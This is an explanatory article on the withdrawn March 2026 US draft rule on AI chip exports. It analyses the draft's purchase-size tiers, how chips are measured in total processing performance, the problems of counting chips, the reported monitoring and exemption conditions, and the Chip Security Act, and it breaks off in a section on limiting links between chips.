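# The purchase-size tiers in the US draft rule on AI chip exports of March 2026

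## The draft rule and the export licences it would have changed

In late February 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent other federal agencies a draft regulation on exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". It would have restricted exports of these chips to anywhere in the world without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The conditions for approval would have become stricter for larger purchases, with steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, according to a 5 March report by Alper and Nellis of Reuters. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, and the government has not published its text.

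### Export licences, AI chips and clusters

An export licence is a government document that permits one specific export transaction. According to the US government's guide *How to get an export license or permit*, 5 percent of US exports need one. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product, the buyer and the destination. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* explains that the exporter is responsible for determining this and for checking how the buyer intends to use the goods.

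The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of most commercial goods, including AI chips. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, summarises its powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through Commerce. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, decides which of them need a licence for which destinations, and investigates violations. It can also require a licence for a "reexport", when an item moves from one foreign country to another, and for a transfer within a single country. Without this power, licensing would do little to prevent diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a barred one.

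BIS can approve exports that require a licence. It attaches a review policy to each licence requirement, which tells exporters in advance whether it will presume denial, presume approval or decide case by case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave examples in a 2023 guide to the chip rules, using Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. CSET said BIS would probably refuse a licence to send H100s to China, would probably grant one for the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company, and would review a sale to a German subsidiary of the Chinese firm Tencent case by case.

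In ordinary speech, an AI chip is a processor that can do the many parallel calculations needed to train or run an AI model. Since October 2023, export rules have classified these chips by measured performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. According to CSET, the full licence requirement covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Gaming chips face lighter controls or none.

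Developers train the largest models on clusters of linked chips that work on one task, so the number of chips matters as well as their quality. CSET suggests that officials lowered the performance threshold in the 2023 rule because they may have worried that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But the rule still tests each product separately. BIS adds up the chips on one circuit board, so that nobody can escape the rule by splitting a processor into pieces, but it does not add up the boards in an order. Whether an order needs a licence, and which kind, is therefore the same for eight boards as for eighty thousand.

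Bloomberg reported that, in practice, AI chip exports to about 40 countries needed a licence in early 2026. The figure probably refers to the list that BIS drew up in October 2023, which CSET counted as 44 countries plus Macau. BIS would reject most applications to ship advanced AI chips to the listed countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It would approve most applications for the countries it added in 2023, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, unless the buyer belonged to a company from an embargoed country. Sales to other countries, such as Germany or Japan, needed no licence unless a party to the sale or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

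A much wider requirement formally remained in effect. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with chip limits by country. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) stated that BIS would not enforce the rule, would publish a regulation to rescind it, and would issue a replacement later. No replacement came that year, and at the end of July Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that the administration had not decided whether to write one. In May 2026 GAO found that the old rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced.

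In practice, buyers in most allied countries could purchase AI chips without a licence. The draft would have required one for almost any purchase.

### From filing to withdrawal

The draft first appeared in public records on 26 February 2026, when the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) posted that it had received it. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that runs the review of new regulations before publication. Other departments can comment and object during that review. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that BIS had filed the draft as a final rule, which an agency intends to put into force rather than propose for public comment. The post also quoted the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which had promised "a more streamlined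 framework" in place of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, published on 5 March, cites a source who said the draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version from BIS. That fits poorly with the word "streamlined". The draft could not have left the department without the signature of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. OMB had until Thursday, 12 March, to return the results of the review.

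Bloomberg had broken the story, and Reuters and Axios published their own accounts the same day. Commerce replied on X within hours. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* quotes the reply. The department denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It then pointed to its agreements on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and acknowledged "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach". The article's headline is overstated, because Commerce confirmed only that it was discussing rules, not what they were.

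A senior White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" and that it ran against the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI technology. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". An industry source criticised it as "diffusion 2.0".

The description of the draft as early is hard to reconcile with the filing. The draft was a sixth version, sent out under a cabinet secretary's authority and listed as a final rule, so somebody in Commerce wanted it in force. The two officials' remarks suggest that Commerce had taken it further than the White House had agreed to. The draft also brought two of the administration's aims into conflict. Axios describes the president as regarding chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries, and Alper and Nellis wrote that a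 worldwide licence requirement would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investment in the United States. But the requirement would also have hindered sales that the White House wanted to promote.

On Friday 13 March, a day after the deadline that Axios had reported, OMB's website listed the review as concluded and the rule as withdrawn, without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. An unnamed US official said, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," and described all the discussions in the press as preliminary. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve global AI supremacy while dealing with national security concerns. People familiar with the draft told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome too, even though Commerce had criticised its predecessor's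 rule as burdensome.

The former official's account is an outsider's guess, but it is the best supported of these because Axios had reported an objection from inside the White House eight days earlier. The timing would fit a draft that failed its interagency review, but no report says which agencies objected or what they objected to.

Commerce did not bring the draft back. The next broad BIS rule on AI chips, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips and exports to five added countries, and it finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

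### The tiers in outline

"Tier" here means a range of purchase sizes, not one of the AI Diffusion Rule's classes of countries, which press reports also call tiers. Each tier had its own conditions. Government-to-government assurances are promises the buyer's government makes to the US government about the chips' security and use. Preclearance is US approval of a project, which the parties must obtain before anyone applies for an export licence.

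| Purchase | What the draft would have required | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A licence with a faster review, or an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that keeps them out of a larger cluster | Tom's Hardware for the review; Alper and Nellis for the exemption |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Preclearance, and government-to-government assurances | Tom's Hardware for preclearance; Alper and Nellis for the assurances |
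| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Alper and Nellis |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees | Alper and Nellis |

The two accounts divide the middle of the range differently. Reuters reports a threshold at 100,000 chips, above which the visits apply. Tom's Hardware describes one broad class of medium-sized projects, all subject to preclearance and possible inspection. They also disagree on the top tier, where Reuters reports investment *or* security guarantees and Tom's Hardware reports both.

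### How good the evidence is

Reuters had the strongest evidence of the news organisations, because its reporters saw a document. Alper and Nellis attribute nearly every detail to "a document seen by Reuters", and once to "the draft seen by Reuters". They do not say whether they had all 129 pages or only a part or summary. Bloomberg and Axios relied on people familiar with the draft. Tom's Hardware names no source of its own for the tiers and probably took them from the first press reports, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

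The official record establishes only the draft rule's title and the dates it was filed and withdrawn. Commerce also said on X that officials were discussing a system modelled on the Gulf agreements, which is consistent with the reported demand for investment. None of the officials quoted by Reuters, Axios or Tom's Hardware confirmed or denied any threshold or condition. Alper and Nellis warned that the rules were not final and could change.

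The broad outline is still fairly certain. The draft would have required licences for exports almost everywhere, with lighter treatment for small orders and political conditions for the largest. But press paraphrases don't reliably show whether a condition was compulsory or only possible, or whether two conditions were joined by "and" or "or", and either detail can change what a tier means.

### What the draft left alone

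The draft would not have affected blacklisted countries such as Russia, which already could not obtain American AI chips, according to Alper and Nellis. China had been in the same position until December 2025, when the administration agreed to let it have Nvidia's second-most advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into the regulations in January, replacing the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review. In early March, national security requirements were still holding up the shipments. It seems to follow that Chinese purchases would have stayed under these separate rules and outside the tiers, although Reuters does not say so explicitly. The draft would have affected China indirectly, by governing sales to third countries from which chips might be diverted there.

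The draft that Reuters saw also "did not touch on" model weights, according to Alper and Nellis. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled exports of chips and, for the first time, of the most advanced models' weights. By Alper and Nellis's description, the draft's tiers would have applied only to hardware. A company could have needed Washington's approval for the chips in a foreign data centre, but the draft would have added no condition on the model it copied there.

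It is less clear how the draft rule would have affected the existing control on weights. The regulatory agenda had included a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule without listing them, and a rule that didn't mention weights might have left the old control in the regulations, unenforced. The control stayed there after the withdrawal until the rule of November 2026 deleted it, as Morrison Foerster report.

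## How the size of a purchase is measured

The draft would have set the conditions of an export licence by the number of chips, but press reports gave that number in two units. Alper and Nellis write only of "chips", while Bloomberg gave the thresholds in GB300s, the GB300 being Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra graphics processing unit (GPU), then the company's top AI product. Treating the two units as the same is a reasonable inference, since both outlets described the same draft on the same day. The choice of unit matters because the chips that need a licence differ widely in power. A thousand chips that only just reach the control threshold of 4,800 TPP have less than a tenth of the computing power of a thousand GB300s.

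### The computing power of one GB300

The official definition of TPP appears in a technical note to the export control list, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist mostly of this arithmetic, repeated over large grids of numbers. The factor of 2 is there because chip makers, by convention, count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speeds on their data sheets already include it. If a chip contains several processing units, its MacTOPS is the sum of their values.

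The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can handle more of them per second, so its advertised speed rises as the numbers get shorter. Multiplying the speed by the bit length offsets this. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 TPP with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

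BIS uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, as the manufacturer advertises it, rather than the speed a customer achieves. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, and their makers advertise a higher "sparse" speed for that case. BIS disregards that speed and uses the "dense" one.

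Nvidia lists the Blackwell Ultra's dense speed as 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations per second, in a 4-bit number format called NVFP4. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the number of bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Nvidia's figure for the full rack, 1,080 petaFLOPS across 72 GPUs, also works out to 15 petaFLOPS per GPU. Using the sparse speed of 20 petaFLOPS would give a TPP of 80,000.

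NVFP4 stores each value in 4 bits, but every block of 16 values also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits. BIS's note refers to the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication and doesn't mention shared scaling factors. Four bits is the natural reading, because the scaling factor applies to the whole block. Counting the extra half bit would raise the result to 67,500.

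At 8 bits, the same GPU reaches 5 petaFLOPS, which gives only 40,000 TPP. The previous model, the plain Blackwell, comes to 40,000 at either 4 or 8 bits. The GB300's whole advantage in TPP therefore comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia promotes mainly for running finished models (inference). SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are the same in both models. A company that trains models with 8-bit numbers would get more memory from a GB300 but no faster basic arithmetic, and its purchase would still count as 50 percent larger than the same number of plain Blackwells under the official measure.

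A single GB300 thus has 12.5 times the computing power at which the full licence requirement begins. It also far exceeds the 21,000 TPP limit for case-by-case review in the January 2026 rule on sales to China (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### What counts as one GB300

The name "GB300" can mean more than one GPU. The G stands for Grace, Nvidia's central processor (CPU), and the B for Blackwell. Nvidia builds its racks from modules called superchips, each with one Grace CPU and two GPUs. Nvidia's specification table for the previous generation uses the name GB200 for one such module. If "GB300" followed that pattern, one GB300 would have 120,000 TPP and every threshold in the draft would double.

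The trade press uses "GB300" in both senses. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e* describes a rack of "GB300 Superchips" and, in the same sentence, 72 "GB300 chips" on 36 superchips. Nvidia also uses the name in a third sense, for the superchip in a desktop computer.

A purchase can also be counted in dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. A Blackwell Ultra has two large dies that work as a single processor. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia shows off its latest data center GPU, the Blackwell Ultra* calls these "two reticle-sized GPUs" and lists a server named HGX B300 NVL16. Nvidia later described the HGX B300 as having eight GPUs. The 16 in the older name probably referred to the dies, which would mean that Nvidia changed how it counted GPUs within a few months.

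| What counts as one | Number in a rack | TPP of one | TPP of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchip | 36 | 120,000 | 4.32 million |
| GPU | 72 | 60,000 | 4.32 million |
| Die | 144 | 30,000 | 4.32 million |

A limit written in TPP would avoid the problem, because a rack's total TPP is the same however its chips are counted. A limit written in chips would need a definition, and a careless one could change a threshold by a factor of two or four. The unit in the draft is most likely a single GPU, because Bloomberg wrote of GB300 *GPUs* and a superchip is not a GPU. On that reading, the thresholds are 60 million, 6 billion and 12 billion TPP.

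### The thresholds in racks, megawatts and dollars

Data centres buy most GB300s as part of the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia puts the maximum power of one GPU at 1,400 watts. The table scales these figures up to the draft's thresholds.

| Purchase | TPP | Racks | Maximum power of the GPUs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 60 million | 14 | 1.4 megawatts |
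| 100,000 GB300s | 6 billion | 1,389 | 140 megawatts |
| 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 2,778 | 280 megawatts |

The whole site needs more than this, because the CPUs, the network and the cooling also use electricity. In Nvidia's plans for its next generation of GPUs, called Rubin, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 GPUs, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else. If a GB300 needs no more than a Rubin, a site with 200,000 GB300s would draw between 280 and 500 megawatts.

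Prices are harder to establish because Nvidia lists none for its racks and refers buyers to its sales staff. Two of the company's disclosures allow a rough estimate for the Rubin generation. Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's new Vera CPUs, brought in $20 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). On 1 December, an Nvidia vice president said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, in the Korean news site iNews24). If Nvidia had shipped 3,000 racks in the earlier quarter, each would have brought in about $6.7 million, or $93,000 per GPU. At that price, the draft's thresholds would correspond to about $93 million, $9 billion and $19 billion.

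This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two disclosures cover different months, and Nvidia probably shipped fewer racks while production was starting up, which would mean each one cost more. The GB300 is older and probably cheaper than a Rubin. But the estimate shows how far apart the draft's tiers were. A university or a medium-sized company might place an order around the lowest threshold, while few buyers anywhere could pay for one at the highest.

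A data centre that Nvidia and a company called Noetra are preparing for Japan's national AI infrastructure falls well inside this range. Its planned 27,500 Rubin GPUs are a little over a quarter of the 100,000 threshold when counted as chips, and equal about 64,000 GB300s in computing power, so the draft would have put the project in the same tier either way. Nvidia's 100-megawatt design, with 40,000 Rubins, equals 93,000 GB300s. Almost any data centre up to that size would have stayed below 100,000 on both measures and avoided the strictest conditions.

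### Orders, sites and owners

A threshold of 1,000 chips is also unclear unless the rule specifies where the chips are and who bought them. Alper and Nellis write of "installations" at the lowest threshold and again at 200,000, of "foreign firms that want up to 100,000 chips" in between, and of "exports of 200,000 chips or more" at the top. The first would count chips by place, the second by owner, and the third by transaction. The draft may have used a different unit for each tier, or the reporters may have varied their wording.

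Three hypothetical buyers show how much the method of measurement matters. The first orders 900 chips for each of ten sites in one country, with a separate order for each site. The second places three orders of 90,000 chips for the same data centre and scraps the first batch before the third arrives. The third is a landlord whose building holds 150,000 chips, 30,000 belonging to each of five tenants.

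| What officials count | Ten small sites | Repeat buyer | Landlord and tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in each order | 900 | 90,000 | 30,000 per tenant |
| Chips at each installation | 900 | 180,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips a company owns in one country | 9,000 | 180,000 | None for the landlord, 30,000 per tenant |
| All chips delivered to a company there over time | 9,000 | 270,000 | None for the landlord, 30,000 per tenant |

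The repeat buyer could fall into any of the three tiers above 1,000 chips, with the same chips in the same building.

Counting each order separately would have fitted most easily into the existing licensing procedure. Anyone applying for a licence to export AI chips must submit a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*. The application must also state the chips' combined TPP, so BIS already receives the figures it would need to assign each order to a tier.

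But buyers control the size of their orders. A single order for 9,000 chips would put the company with ten sites above the lowest threshold, but it could stay below by sending ten purchase orders. The repeat buyer could collect 270,000 chips while staying in the tier that ends at 100,000. BIS officials would see all the applications and might well notice the pattern, but they would need a rule that let them add the orders together. Splitting orders would have helped a buyer less in the lowest tier, because the exemption Alper and Nellis describe also required software to keep the chips out of a larger cluster. They mention no such condition for bigger purchases.

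Counting chips by installation is closer to what a security official presumably cares about, since chips in the same place can work together on one task. It also suits inspections, because inspectors have to visit sites. But it is hard to define where a site ends, since a company can put up two buildings on neighbouring plots or connect distant ones with fast links. BIS dealt with this in its November 2026 rule by adding together data centres that operate as a unified whole, as Morrison Foerster explain.

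The landlord's building raises a different problem if officials count every chip under one roof. The first three tenants would bring the total to 90,000 chips, below the 100,000 threshold. The fourth would bring it to 120,000 and so face stricter conditions than the first three for an identical purchase. The landlord, who controls the doors and the power supply, might never apply for a licence.

The AI Diffusion Rule allowed trusted data centre operators to obtain a standing authorisation in place of individual licences. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that the owner of the computing equipment should apply for it. BIS acknowledged there that one company may own the building, another guard it and a third own the chips, and it reserved the right to demand written assurances from the companies that weren't applying. Under that approach, each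 tenant would have counted separately, and the landlord would have had to answer questions about security.

An operator with a national authorisation also received its own TPP allocation in the host country. A limit on a company's chips in one country is harder to evade by splitting orders or sites, and it would have put the company with ten sites in the middle of the range. Buyers could still divide their purchases among subsidiaries, but BIS could address this by counting purchases by ultimate parent company, since its China rules already depend on where that parent is headquartered. Companies could also still avoid the limit by spreading chips across countries. Ten sites in ten countries would count as 900 chips each, which may be sensible if the aim is to prevent a large concentration of chips in one place, but less so if the aim is to limit one company.

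A running total is the hardest measure to evade, because every delivery adds to it and nothing is subtracted. The AI Diffusion Rule used one for countries. BIS counted exports against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025 and published a table of the TPP it had "licensed to date". But a running total also includes chips that no longer exist. In the example, the repeat buyer never has more than 180,000 chips in use, but its total reaches 270,000. A company that only replaced old equipment would therefore eventually reach the top tier. A regulation could avoid this by subtracting retired chips, but officials would then have to verify that the owner had destroyed them rather than sold them.

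The reports don't make clear which method the draft used, so claims about which tier a buyer would have fallen into are reliable only for buyers with one site, one owner and one order.

### How a fixed number of chips ages

Even with a precise definition of how to count chips, the same number of chips would have come to represent more computing power within the year. Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU's dense speed at 4 bits as 35 petaFLOPS, which comes to 140,000 TPP, two and a third times that of the GB300. (The 50 petaFLOPS in the same specification is the sparse speed.) The next table shows the TPP of four models, calculated from Nvidia's specifications. It uses the 8-bit speed for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, because Nvidia lists no 4-bit speed for it.

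| GPU | TPP of one | TPP of 100,000 | Number needed for 6 billion TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 16,000 | 1.6 billion | 375,000 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 4 billion | 150,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 6 billion | 100,000 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 14 billion | about 43,000 |

A limit of 100,000 chips therefore allows almost nine times as much computing power with Rubins as with Hoppers. The draft's highest threshold, 200,000 GB300s, has the same computing power as about 86,000 Rubins. If the draft counted every chip as one, a buyer could have bought those 86,000 Rubins, stayed below 100,000 chips, and avoided the stricter conditions that Alper and Nellis report for larger purchases.

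The same thing would have happened at the lowest threshold. 박 describes a plan by Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn to deliver seven Vera Rubin racks in a single container as a ready-made data centre. The container would hold 504 GPUs, about half the number at which the simpler treatment ended, but would have more computing power than 1,000 GB300s.

Chips more powerful than the GB300 were already close when the draft circulated. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, the 1,000 Vera Rubin racks that Nvidia ships each month contain 72,000 GPUs, with as much computing power as 168,000 GB300s. If the tiers had been set by a simple count of chips, Commerce would have had to revise them almost every year to keep pace with new products.

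TPP is an imperfect guide to real speed, however. The technical commentary *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) estimated in January that the Rubin rack would run most existing software only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 rack, less than the TPP ratio of 2.3, depending on whether calculation or communication between the chips was the bottleneck. Nvidia, by contrast, projects that Rubin can train a certain type of large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 rack, a larger gain than the TPP ratio of 3.5 between those two. A limit in TPP would thus somewhat overstate or understate a Rubin's power in use, whereas a plain count of chips would treat it as equal to a Hopper.

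A threshold in TPP always stands for the same amount of computing power, but it takes fewer chips to reach as chips improve. Six billion TPP is equivalent to 1,389 racks of GB300s but only 595 racks of Rubins. Over time, more ordinary purchases would therefore pass a fixed TPP threshold and face the stricter review, whereas a threshold set as a number of chips would let increasingly powerful clusters avoid that review. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS left itself room to adjust by not setting TPP allocations for later years, because it expected security needs, the technology and the industry to change.

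Officials may have seen this problem too. Alper and Nellis name both Nvidia and its competitor AMD as exporters that the draft would have covered. If the draft really set its limits in GB300s, it must have included some way to convert AMD's chips into GB300s, most obviously TPP. The draft may even have stated the thresholds in TPP, with Bloomberg's sources converting them into a product that readers would recognise. In the rule of November 2026, the threshold for remote access by Chinese and certain other companies is 12,000,000 TPP, which equals exactly 200 GB300s. This suggests that officials may have first chosen a number of GB300s and then converted it to TPP.

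The Reuters reporters, however, saw a document and referred to chips throughout their article. They may have simplified, but the more literal reading is that the draft counted chips. Measuring purchases by total processing performance (TPP) instead would have made little difference for GB300s in March 2026. For Rubins, it would have lowered the draft's three thresholds to about 430, 43,000 and 86,000 chips.

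## Fewer than 1,000 chips: simplified review and exemption

Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips (at most 13 full racks of GB300s) would have faced the lightest requirements under the draft. Bloomberg reported that they would go through a fairly simple review, with some exemptions, while Alper and Nellis wrote that even installations of this size "could need a license". Calling these buyers "exempt" conflates three legal situations.

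| Situation | What the exporter does before shipping | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No licence requirement | Checks the product, the buyer and the destination | The exporter |
| Exemption from the licence | Makes the same checks and meets the exemption's conditions | The exporter, who is liable for mistakes |
| Licence after a simple review | Applies to BIS and waits for an answer | BIS |

The two reports are consistent if the draft required a licence by default, exempted exporters who met certain conditions, and gave everyone else below 1,000 chips a simple review, but this is an inference. Neither outlet explained what made the review simple. It could have been a shorter form, a deadline for officials or a presumption of approval.

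Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that the draft's exemptions would most likely have been "license exceptions", the term US regulations use for exemptions of this kind. The chips would have remained controlled items. If a buyer moved them or broke the conditions, the permission could lapse. A general prohibition in the export rules would then bar anyone who knew of the violation, including a company that services the chips, from dealing with them.

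Even the exemption would have added obligations for a German or Japanese company, which generally needed no licence. It might have made small purchases easier in the roughly 40 countries where exports already needed a licence, though Reuters does not report whether it would have applied there.

### The two conditions

Alper and Nellis report two conditions for the exemption. The exporter, "such as Nvidia or Advanced Micro Devices", would have to monitor the chips. The recipient would have to agree to use software that prevents anyone from linking them to other chips to form a cluster.

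It is unclear what the exporter would have had to monitor (the chips' location, use or owner), for how long, and whether it would have had to report to BIS. The technical methods described below could have met the conditions, but it is not publicly known whether the draft called for any of them.

The condition on linking was presumably meant to stop buyers from joining exempt chips to chips outside the purchase. Read literally, it would have made a GB300 rack useless, because the rack already links 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one machine.

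### How an exporter could monitor chips abroad

An exporter would have to identify the chip it is communicating with, estimate the chip's location, compare that estimate with the approved location, and act if the two differ.

Identification is the most developed part. Nvidia offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the result with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The signed check works on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, which can still use the service.

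The location is harder to establish. A GPS signal is easy to fake, and a customer can simply type in a false address. The most promising alternative is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

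An exporter that sells chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could check their location by timing their replies to a server in Singapore. A reply after 6 milliseconds means that the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. An ordinary computer left in Kuala Lumpur couldn't answer in the chip's place either, if the reply must carry a signature that only the chip can produce. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper, judged delay-based methods difficult to fake for these reasons. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated such a method on Nvidia's H100s.

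Detours and delays on real networks make the location estimate less accurate. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, and it can't show whether chips have moved to the building next door.

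CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares this method with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team considered in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only ping-based verification and in-person inspections met the team's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. It still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results.

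According to Reuters, the draft would have assigned the monitoring to the exporter. This could be difficult when chips are not sold directly to their users. Feldgoise points out that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that the company that ships it abroad may have no technical access to it afterwards. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings, to avoid conflicts of interest. The draft's arrangement could create such a conflict, because an exporter that reports a missing chip may be reporting its own customer.

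### What companies and officials already do

When Nvidia presented its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, the software was optional, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking or kill switches. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are young cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. It judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and it will keep checking some customers' sites in person.

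US authorities have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Authorities can use these devices to follow a shipment to a smuggler's warehouse, but the devices can't replace years of monitoring at a data centre.

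An exporter could thus have met a basic monitoring condition in March 2026 for customers willing to install the software. No system then covered every small buyer in the world, including unwilling ones, and none does now.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of monitoring. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, the same month Commerce withdrew its draft. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would join a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

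The committee's version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. Commerce would decide what qualifies. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits at the buyer's site, pings from a trusted server, and certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

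The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds two and a half weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

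The bill would support only one of the draft's two conditions. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the law as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The quoted words only mean that the law does not require such mechanisms, although the fund, which supports the bill, describes the clause as a prohibition. Software that stops chips from connecting hinders their functionality, so Commerce would probably need another legal basis to demand it, such as its general power to attach conditions to exports.

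### How software could limit linking

Training a large model requires fast links between chips because they must constantly exchange intermediate results. This traffic runs over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, inside a GB300 rack and over the data centre's network between racks. A limit on linking chips would have to control both types of connection.

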